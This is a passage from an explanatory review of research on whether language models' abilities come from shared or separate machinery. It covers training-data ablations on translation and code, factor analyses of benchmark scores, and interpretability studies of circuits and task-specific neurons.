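Removing the bilingual pages made little difference to results on XQuAD and MLQA, which test understanding across languages, for instance with a German passage and an English question. So a model can learn to connect the meanings of two languages from separate texts in each, but it needs some translations to learn to translate.

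Part of the damage was that the model often didn't translate at all. When Shao and colleagues asked for German, the model trained without bilingual pages produced it only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Most of its other outputs just repeated the English. Even when it did write German, it scored less than half as high as the other model. Its translations usually preserved who did what but lost details. One left "immediately" out of a sentence about student grants, and another turned a man's "kids" into his "family".

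Shao and colleagues also report that scores on tests of reasoning and understanding within a single language were about the same with and without the bilingual pages. Some of those results are weak evidence because the models were close to guessing. On ARC, a science test whose questions mostly have four options, the models got about 23% right in German with the bilingual pages and 24% without. The better evidence comes from some easier tests, where scores were well above chance and also stayed level.

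In one comparison in *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) avoided the budget problem by training two models of 1.1 billion parameters on the same text, arranged differently. The text combined mostly English data with a collection of English, Chinese and Indonesian sentences. One model saw each Chinese or Indonesian sentence next to its English translation, and the other saw it next to a random English sentence. The model that saw translations scored 22.0 when translating from English into Indonesian, and the other scored 2.0. From Indonesian into English, they scored 27.5 and 14.7.

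The ability the models gained could be very narrow. When Qorib and colleagues ended training with English-to-Indonesian pairs only, the model scored 44.2 in that direction and 0.07 from Indonesian to English. A person who could translate into Indonesian would surely manage some translation back into English. When the translations came at the beginning of training instead, the model lost the ability soon after they ran out. Qorib and colleagues trained only one model per setting, but luck is an unlikely explanation for gaps this large.

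### Does code improve reasoning?

The best-known evidence that code helps with other tasks comes from Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, which Cohere's research lab first released in 2024. They trained 64 models, with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In the main comparison, a text-only model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Another trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. The second model saw less than half as much ordinary text, yet its average score on 11 tests of reasoning in plain language was 8.8% higher. (These are relative figures, so a model that got 50% of the questions right would improve to about 54%.)

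The study's best all-round recipe started with equal amounts of code and text, then switched to mostly text. The resulting model scored 8.2% above the text-only model on reasoning and about 4% above it on factual knowledge. A model trained on equal amounts throughout gained only 3.2% on reasoning, so the order of the data seems to matter too.

Petty and colleagues got more mixed results with models of 374 million parameters, training five for each data mixture. More code made the models better at arithmetic, and better at turning sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas when the sentences combined familiar parts in new ways. The share of outputs with balanced brackets hardly changed, so the models seem to have become better at working out which word plays which role, rather than just at writing well-formed formulas.

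Code also made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, recognising what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions. This happened in the additive design too, so a loss of ordinary text can't fully explain it. Across a large set of multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, code significantly widened the spread of effects, but the average effect was not significant.

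A much larger study by Zhao, Fang and colleagues, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), seems to contradict the 2024 finding. They drew their data from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanation, such as worked problems in science or finance. They removed only the standalone programs and increased the amount of everything else. As expected, programming scores fell sharply. But the models trained with standalone code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics than those trained without it, again in relative terms. The gap was 23% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and almost zero on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

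The model trained without code saw more mathematics, because mathematics was among the data that replaced the code. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their result as the effect of substituting one kind of data for another under a fixed budget. The experiment shows that an extra token of standalone code does less for mathematical ability than an extra token of the rest of the corpus, but it does not show that code damages that ability.

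Zhao and colleagues repeated the ablation on four smaller models in the same study, and the results support only part of the main result. All four had a higher average mathematics score without code, by 1.3 to 5.0 points. But on OlympiadBench, where the main experiment had shown a 47% loss from code, all four did better with code.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a benefit because they counted too much as code. Aryabumi and colleagues' code data included markup files such as HTML and Markdown, which are often mostly ordinary writing. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the gains in reasoning came from text that works through a problem step by step, sometimes with code alongside. This explanation is plausible, but the 2026 ablation does not test it directly, because the mixed pages stayed in both models' data. The explanation also leaves out the order of training, which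 mattered in the earlier study.

Another experiment in the same paper provides the best evidence for the idea. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose, then used it to find solutions in their mathematics data that were laid out like programs, with explicit subgoals, indented steps and checks. When they replaced some of the other mathematics data with these solutions, keeping the total amount the same, average mathematics scores rose by 17.6% and programming scores fell by only about 1%. However, scores on the easy GSM8K problems fell by 6.3%. The selected solutions were also about five times as long as typical ones, so some of the benefit may have come from fuller explanations rather than structure.

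Mathematics data helped with one kind of programming task and hurt another. Adding it to the mixture raised scores on competitive programming problems from Codeforces by 37%, even though it took the place of other data. But it lowered scores by 17% on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does. Since mathematics data affected programming, the models were not simply bundles of separate skills, each with its own data.

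### How much of a helpful ingredient?

Rubin (October 2026) measured the effect of increasing the share of one kind of training data in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*. Ordinary Python code always made up 70% of the data. In the main comparison, the other 30% was some combination of programming requests with answers and 12 artificial tasks, such as predicting the output of a tiny program or finding the way through a maze. After the same fine-tuning, each model made 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems.

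| Requests with answers | Artificial tasks | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 75% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.7% |
| 75% | 25% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 19.5% |

A model trained on Python alone solved 16.5%. So the artificial tasks seem to have helped in small amounts, but they did not help as the only addition. The differences are small: the model trained with the best mixture solved 37 problems, and the one trained with the programming requests alone solved 32. The fine-tuning also used the same set of requests, which gave that source an advantage.

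More generally, Rubin found that a model can learn a task well without getting better at anything else. For 10 of the 12 artificial tasks, more examples made the model improve faster on the task itself, yet a mixture made up only of these tasks gave the worst result in the table. Rubin also tried an automatic method that gives more training time to whichever data is expected to reduce loss fastest. It cut the programming requests to just over 1% of the mixture, and the resulting models' solve rates were 2.4 to 11.0 percentage points lower than those of models trained on fixed mixtures.

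This complicates the previous section's argument from prediction. Lower loss on varied text tends to bring more abilities, but the data that lowers loss fastest is not necessarily the data that improves a particular ability.

Training on one kind of data sometimes helps with very different kinds. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), researchers trained language models partly on artificial sequences that require keeping track of a changing memory. The benefit was clearer on questions that require combining several facts than in text prediction, where it did not always appear. Slightly altered sequences did not produce the same benefits. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) describes a search for programs whose output makes good early training data. Programs chosen for their effect on planning puzzles such as Sokoban prepared networks for ordinary text about as well as programs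 chosen for text. Both results suggest that some of what a network learns early is quite general, although neither study used a model close to full size.

### Skills that need other skills first

In all these experiments, other data makes an ability better or worse. A model might even be unable to learn some narrow skills without broader training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, constructed a task where this is nearly true. They extended the hidden-bits task from Michaud's earlier work on the quantization model so that some skills build on others.

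Each input is a string of 64 random bits plus four switches. Each switch is linked to its own hidden set of four bits. If only the first switch is on, the network must determine whether the first set contains an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, it must do the same for all 16 bits together. This combined task is very hard to learn directly, because a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing. There are also about $4.9 \times 10^{14}$ ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four.

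Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They also trained 40 networks on a mixture of the combined task and the four simple ones, and 27 learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million examples. A network trained on the mixture probably learns to compute the four simple answers first, and then has to combine only those four values instead of 16 bits. Networks with two hidden layers learned the combined task faster and more often than networks with one, as this explanation predicts. But networks with one hidden layer also did better with the mixture, so the mixture must have some further benefit that the researchers did not identify.

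This might help explain why the best systems in many narrow fields are general models that developers have trained further. But Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived", and they note that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. The broad training in their experiment also included only the exact components of the harder skill. A developer who knew the components of a skill such as programming could perhaps train a specialist on those and leave out unrelated subjects such as Roman history. The case for training on everything is stronger when nobody knows which components matter.

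Another way to make a specialist model is to train a general one and then remove the parts the specialist doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of hidden-bit tasks. They removed the neurons that mattered least to one family, then briefly trained the network on that family to restore its performance. Often the network could still do some of the other family's tasks, because the two families shared neurons. The amount of sharing varied a lot between networks.

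The researchers could separate the skills better by training the network further on the family they wanted to keep, while adding a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the parameters $\theta_i$ attached to one neuron. The penalty pushes all the parameters of some neurons towards zero, so fewer neurons do the useful computation. After this step, the researchers could remove many more neurons, and the unwanted skill didn't come back.

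They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small general language model, into a Python specialist. Removing neurons and retraining took less data than training a specialist of the same size from scratch. But after enough retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. This suggests that the model has no distinct set of Python neurons, or that their method could not find one. They did not test what else the smaller models could do, so the experiment does not show whether Python can be separated from the model's other abilities.

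### From small models to large ones

These experiments support the claim that one training process yields many abilities, but with qualifications. PaLM had no translation module or translation objective, but its training data contained a large set of example translations, and small models trained without such examples translated much worse. Broad training therefore works partly because varied text includes small amounts of very relevant data. Transfer between different kinds of data also occurs, but it is selective, and a kind of data that helps with one task can easily hurt another.

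How far this applies to the leading models is uncertain, because the removal experiments used models with no more than a few billion parameters. Larger models could depend less on any one slice of data. In the PaLM study, removing translations lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 59% and the 8-billion-parameter model's by only 8%. Both trained on the same number of examples, which was probably too few for the larger one. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and Shao and colleagues tested only one.

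Different kinds of data may also compete partly because the model is small. As the last section described, small networks tend to spend their capacity on common tasks and neglect rare ones. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports a similar conflict in fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model. With examples chosen for mathematics, the model scored 42.5% on a mathematics competition and 20.4% on a programming test. With examples chosen for code, it scored 28.3% on the competition and 25.2% on the programming test. The paper attributes the conflict to limited capacity and leaves open whether larger models have the same problem.

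In experiments by Aryabumi and colleagues, by contrast, the trade-off between language tasks and writing code increased as the models grew from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks*, cost kept the researchers from testing much larger models, but they expected their findings to hold for those models too.

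Experiments on small models also can't tell us much about abilities those models barely have. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the 1-billion-parameter model got 4.2% of the OlympiadBench problems right with code in its data and 0.6% without. We can't infer much from such scores about how code affects a model that can write long proofs. Retraining a leading model without one kind of data would be a better test, but it would cost about as much as the original training. Briakou and colleagues counted the translations in the training data of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, but tested the effect of removing them only on much smaller versions.

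## Statistical studies of scores across many models

Developers and independent testers have published thousands of test scores for AI models, so researchers can look for links between abilities without training new models. If models that do well at history also tend to do well at algebra, something connects the two abilities, at least across models. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, *g* or general intelligence, explained the correlations.

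### How factor analysis works

Suppose that four models take four tests, with these results in percent:

| Model | Translation | History | Algebra | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 67 | 55 | 46 |
| B | 71 | 65 | 57 | 56 |
| C | 65 | 59 | 39 | 38 |
| D | 63 | 49 | 49 | 40 |

The averages are 70, 60, 50 and 45, and each test has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 7 points. To find the correlation between two tests, multiply each model's distance from the average on one test by its distance on the other. Then take the mean of these products and divide it by both standard deviations. For translation and history, this gives

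$$r = \frac{(11)(7) + (1)(5) + (-5)(-1) + (-7)(-11)}{4 \cdot 7 \cdot 7} = \frac{164}{196} \approx 0.84$$

A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all, at least in a straight-line prediction. The correlation matrix lists the results for every pair:

| | Translation | History | Algebra | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
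| History | 0.84 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Algebra | 0.63 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Programming | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1 |

All of these numbers are positive, a pattern that psychologists call a positive manifold. Principal component analysis gives each model a single number that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. This number, called the first component, is the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most between models. In this example the best weights are equal, so the first component is just a model's total score. A test's loading is its correlation with the component, which here is 0.86 for every test. The square of the loading, 0.73, is the share of that test's variance that the component explains. Because this share is the same for all four tests, the component explains 73% of the variance in the whole table.

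The second component explains as much of the remaining variance as possible. Translation and history have loadings of +0.43 on it, while algebra and programming have loadings of −0.43, so it separates models that are better with words from models that are better with symbols. It explains 18% of the total variance, and a third component explains the last 8%.

Factor analysis is closely related, but it assumes that hidden factors produce the scores. With one factor,

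$$z_{ij} = \lambda_i f_j + e_{ij}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is model $j$'s standardised score on test $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the test's loading, $f_j$ is the model's level on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to that test. Researchers use both methods, so the percentages in different studies aren't strictly comparable.

Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in a same-sized table of random numbers. When the sample is small, such as four models, random numbers can easily produce a strong-looking factor.

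### One factor or several?

*AI Cartography* (2026) expresses the modular view of AI as a statistical model in which each benchmark (a standard test) measures a separate ability and the abilities are uncorrelated. The data clearly contradict this model, but researchers disagree about what should replace it.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the models' abilities were "not monolithic". Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and next-token prediction, together explained 82% of the variance. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor but lower on next-token prediction. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers expected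 with so few language models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they got by removing near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The scores fit a structure with a general factor and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, but not the one they had expected from a theory of human intelligence, which had four group factors under a general one. They calculated that the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance by dividing the sum of its squared loadings, 7.87, by the number of tests.

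Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reported that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, but that up to three factors passed parallel analysis.

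These results conflict less than they appear to. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which correlated with one another at 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. Another researcher could describe that overlap as a general factor with three narrower factors beneath it.

### Epoch AI's single scale

The research group Epoch AI has gone a step further by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

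$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 12%. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can compare two models that have no test in common.

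Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They say that a single number can't really capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variance on average. This good fit is evidence for a general factor, but the existence of the scale is not, because the formula assumes such a factor.

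Epoch AI now publishes the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and a slightly lower 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, covers what a single score for general capability leaves out. The first principal component of the benchmark scores explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second had positive weights on tests of operating a computer, doing simulated office work and running a factory in a video game, and negative weights on tests of video and visual understanding and very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models, which have a reputation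 for agentic coding, were at one end of this second component, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o were at the other.

The second component was only borderline statistically significant, and Burnham had to estimate missing scores from similar models. But the prediction errors of Ho and colleagues' formula show a similar pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

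### Lopsided models

Even with a strong general factor, a model can be much better at some tasks than others. In the invented table, A and B have the same total, so they tie on the first component, but A is 10 points better at translation and B is 10 points better at programming. If a factor explains 75% of the variance in a test, the other 25% means that a model's actual score typically differs from the score predicted from the factor by half a standard deviation ($\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$).

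As of December 2026, Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but worse at other things.

Correlations can't reveal a weakness that all models share. If every model in the invented table lost 30 points on programming, the correlation matrix would stay the same. Haznitrama and colleagues found a weakness that many models share. They used a game in which a player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid reopening boxes already ruled out. GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.989 when it also got a text description that added no information. Among 11 human players, the format made no significant difference.

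This game was one of three cognitive tests. The models' average scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, though the figure is imprecise because there were only ten models. Models that did better on the benchmarks also tended to do better on these tests, even though most had a weakness with images that people don't have.

### Which models and which tests

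The strength of a general factor depends on the range of models in the sample. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so scores on different tests will correlate when the sample includes both. Epoch AI warns that this inflates some of the correlations it reports. Among models of similar age and size, smaller differences, such as a developer's priorities, account for more of the variation in scores.

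Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has weakened with the arrival of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought. The first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The later group is so small that this is weak evidence, and Krakauer presents the numbers as provisional.

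The choice of tests also matters. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from the same collection, MMLU, and the three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity probably inflated their general factor. They reply that even the purely verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test have an average correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60, lower than the 0.73 they found for language models.

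A less obvious selection effect is that these samples consist almost entirely of models intended to be general. Adding chess programs and dedicated translation systems, with a score of zero for everything they can't attempt, would weaken the general factor considerably. The studies compare general models with one another, so they can't show that a general model is better than a collection of special-purpose systems.

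Even among general models, a single score may leave out something useful. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied this as a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures. The data covered 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work or involve using tools over many steps. Zhu tested in two ways whether these four "economic" benchmarks measure anything distinct from general ability.

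Only one factor passed the first test, parallel analysis, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. For the second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%.

The two tests therefore give different results, but the improvement is small. It reversed when Zhu used decision-tree prediction methods, which were less accurate overall. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so a single number seems to leave out a little information about all kinds of tests, rather than a separate ability for economic work.

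### What makes abilities rise together?

The most serious objection is that a general factor may only reflect each model's size and training budget. To test this, researchers can predict each score from the model's size or release date, subtract the prediction, and analyse what is left.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) did this with model size, using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. Krakauer and Zhu used release date, partly because leading developers rarely publish their models' sizes.

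| Study | What the researcher removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Effect of size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Effect of release date | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Effect of release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |

In each case the pattern weakened but remained. These estimates are rough, especially Krakauer's, which comes from 19 models. Zhu's uncertainty range for the 14.9-point fall runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33. Models of equal size can still differ greatly in data quality and post-training, either of which, like size, could raise many scores at once.

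Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks had in common. In Kearns's preferred analysis, three main factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. But that analysis both included size and rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. Rescaling alone gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so including size can't be the main reason that the single factor broke up.

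Zhu points out that removing the effect of release date also removes real progress. Newer models are better partly because developers have found better ways to train them. If one improvement in training raises scores in translation, algebra and programming together, that is an important fact about general models, even if release dates predict the rise.

Burnham describes two possible explanations for such a pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, which developers do because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not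 also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman's theory, showing that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 400 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 100 of them at random. Any two tests will share 25 skills on average. If all the skills matter equally, pairs of tests will typically have a correlation of about 0.25. On Michaud and colleagues' theory of pretraining, larger models simply acquire more separate skills, which would strengthen this effect.

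Some researchers would prefer to drop the idea of a hidden ability altogether. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, and $Q$ is the distribution of tasks. The paper contrasts this definition with the view that every result depends on an internal quantity called intelligence. As evidence against that view, it shows that scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, don't closely follow the rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a weak test, because people may vote for an answer's style as well as its correctness. The definition also depends on the choice of $Q$, and a different choice could reverse the ranking of two models. Still, the paper is right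 that a model can be general without having a single general ability.

Scores show that abilities rise together across models, but not that those abilities share machinery inside any one model. A developer could build a product from 100 separate networks, one for each task, and enlarge all of them in every new version. The scores would then rise together, and factor analysis would find a very strong general factor. Only experiments on a model's internal parts, which Kearns also recommends, could distinguish shared machinery from separate networks.

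## Studies of the inside of trained networks

To find out whether a model's abilities share machinery, researchers examine the parts of the trained network and interfere with them.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which passes through dozens of layers that each add to its values. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and neurons process the information already in the hidden state. The number that a part of the network produces for a given input is called its activation.

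### Finding features, tracing circuits and switching parts off

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of simpler patterns, which they call features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $b$ is a constant, $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, and $a_j$ is how active that feature is. For any one input, nearly all the $a_j$ are zero. One public set for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 16,384 features per layer for a hidden state of 2,304 numbers. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most. If those passages are all about Texas, they label it a Texas feature.

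A circuit is a set of parts that carry out some computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then discarded the weak links. The main chain ran from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed directly to "Austin".

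This diagram describes the second network, which only approximates the model, so the researchers also had to test the diagram on the model itself. When they turned down the Texas features and turned up California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Patching is a way to find important parts without labelling features. Researchers run two nearly identical inputs, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", and copy one part's activation from one run into the other. If the answer moves towards that of the other input, the part matters. Testing every neuron this way would be slow, so attribution patching uses an estimate:

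$$\text{importance}_i \approx (a_i' - a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

where $a_i$ and $a_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the two inputs, and $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other.

Researchers can also ablate part of a trained network, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and see which tasks fail. They need to compare the results with those from ablating randomly chosen parts, since removing almost any part could do some damage.

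### Parts that serve several tasks

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used similar circuits each time, with language-independent features for "small" and for "opposite" and separate features that tracked the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in all three circuit diagrams.

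The researchers then changed one set of features at a time. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the language of each prompt. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. These results are strong evidence that the model uses shared machinery across languages, although the synonym features had to be about six times as active as in the prompt they came from.

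In a broader test, they counted the features that were active for both a paragraph and its translation. Features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more. Sharing was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Shared features could explain why Shao and colleagues' models answered questions across languages fairly well after training without bilingual pages. In Haiku, however, these features tend to promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

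Some features also serve tasks that seem unrelated. To add 36 and 59, Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum and separately works out its last digit. One feature in the second calculation responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year, 1995, is the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, which suggests that it uses the same arithmetic for both tasks.

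Haiku also planned rhymes in advance, although it predicts one token at a time and nobody had built it to plan. It continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" while the model was writing 25 other poems, and the new line ended with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

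The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the same parts to plan a rhyme and to plan a software project.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two whole circuits in GPT-2 Medium, a smaller version of GPT-2. One task was to complete a short story about Matthew and Robert having fun at school. The story ends with the words "Robert gave a ring to". Some attention heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads, called mover heads, away from "Robert", so that they copy the remaining name, "Matthew", into the prediction.

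In the other task, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that were important for either task, 25 were important for both. The main difference was that the colour task used heads that direct the mover heads to the right object, while the inhibition heads gave no useful signal. Merullo and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap can't be measured exactly. Another known GPT-2 circuit, for choosing a larger number, has almost nothing in common with the one for names, so circuits for different tasks don't automatically overlap.

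GPT-2 Medium was right only 49.6% of the time on the colour task. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours, along with one head that lowers the probability of whatever it attends to. This was not a useful improvement, since the researchers had to tell the model which colours were wrong. The more important result is that changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names, so this part of the circuit does the same job in both tasks.

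### Specialists that nobody designed

Other studies have looked for parts of a network that serve only one kind of task. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and selected the units (single numbers in the hidden state) that responded much more strongly to the sentences.

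Before ablation, all the models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". After the researchers ablated the 1% of units most selective for language, the models wrote gibberish such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Ablating the same number of random units did little harm. Ablating even the most selective 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on grammar tests.

The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models had reasoning units whose removal impaired performance as expected, and only four had social units whose removal did so. These models had at most 13 billion parameters.

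In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much clearer divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They divided 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and used attribution patching to identify the 0.1% of neurons most important to each task. For two tasks of the same kind, the neurons important to both made up 12.9% of those important to either. For tasks of different kinds, the figure was 3.0%.

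They then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the models on the others:

| Neurons disabled | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues argue that the pattern does not just reflect vocabulary, even though social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. One of their reasons is that GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

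The results are also evidence of sharing. Arithmetic and code use many of the same neurons, which fits the training experiments in which mathematics data improved some kinds of programming. Two random sets of neurons of this size would overlap by less than 0.1%, so even the 3.0% overlap is far more than expected by chance.

The method may also miss some shared machinery, because comparing near-identical inputs reveals only the parts of the model that make the answers differ. It misses parts that do the same work for both inputs, such as recognising that the input is a sum. A neuron that responds in the same way to "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" gets an importance of zero, even if the model could not add without it.

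The two studies' results on language may differ because they selected units in different ways. AlKhamissi and colleagues' models could not do any task posed in words without their language units, while Han and colleagues' models reasoned almost as well without their language neurons. The first study's contrast between sentences and nonsense probably selects units that a model needs to read at all, while the second study's attribution patching selects neurons that choose between "is" and "are".

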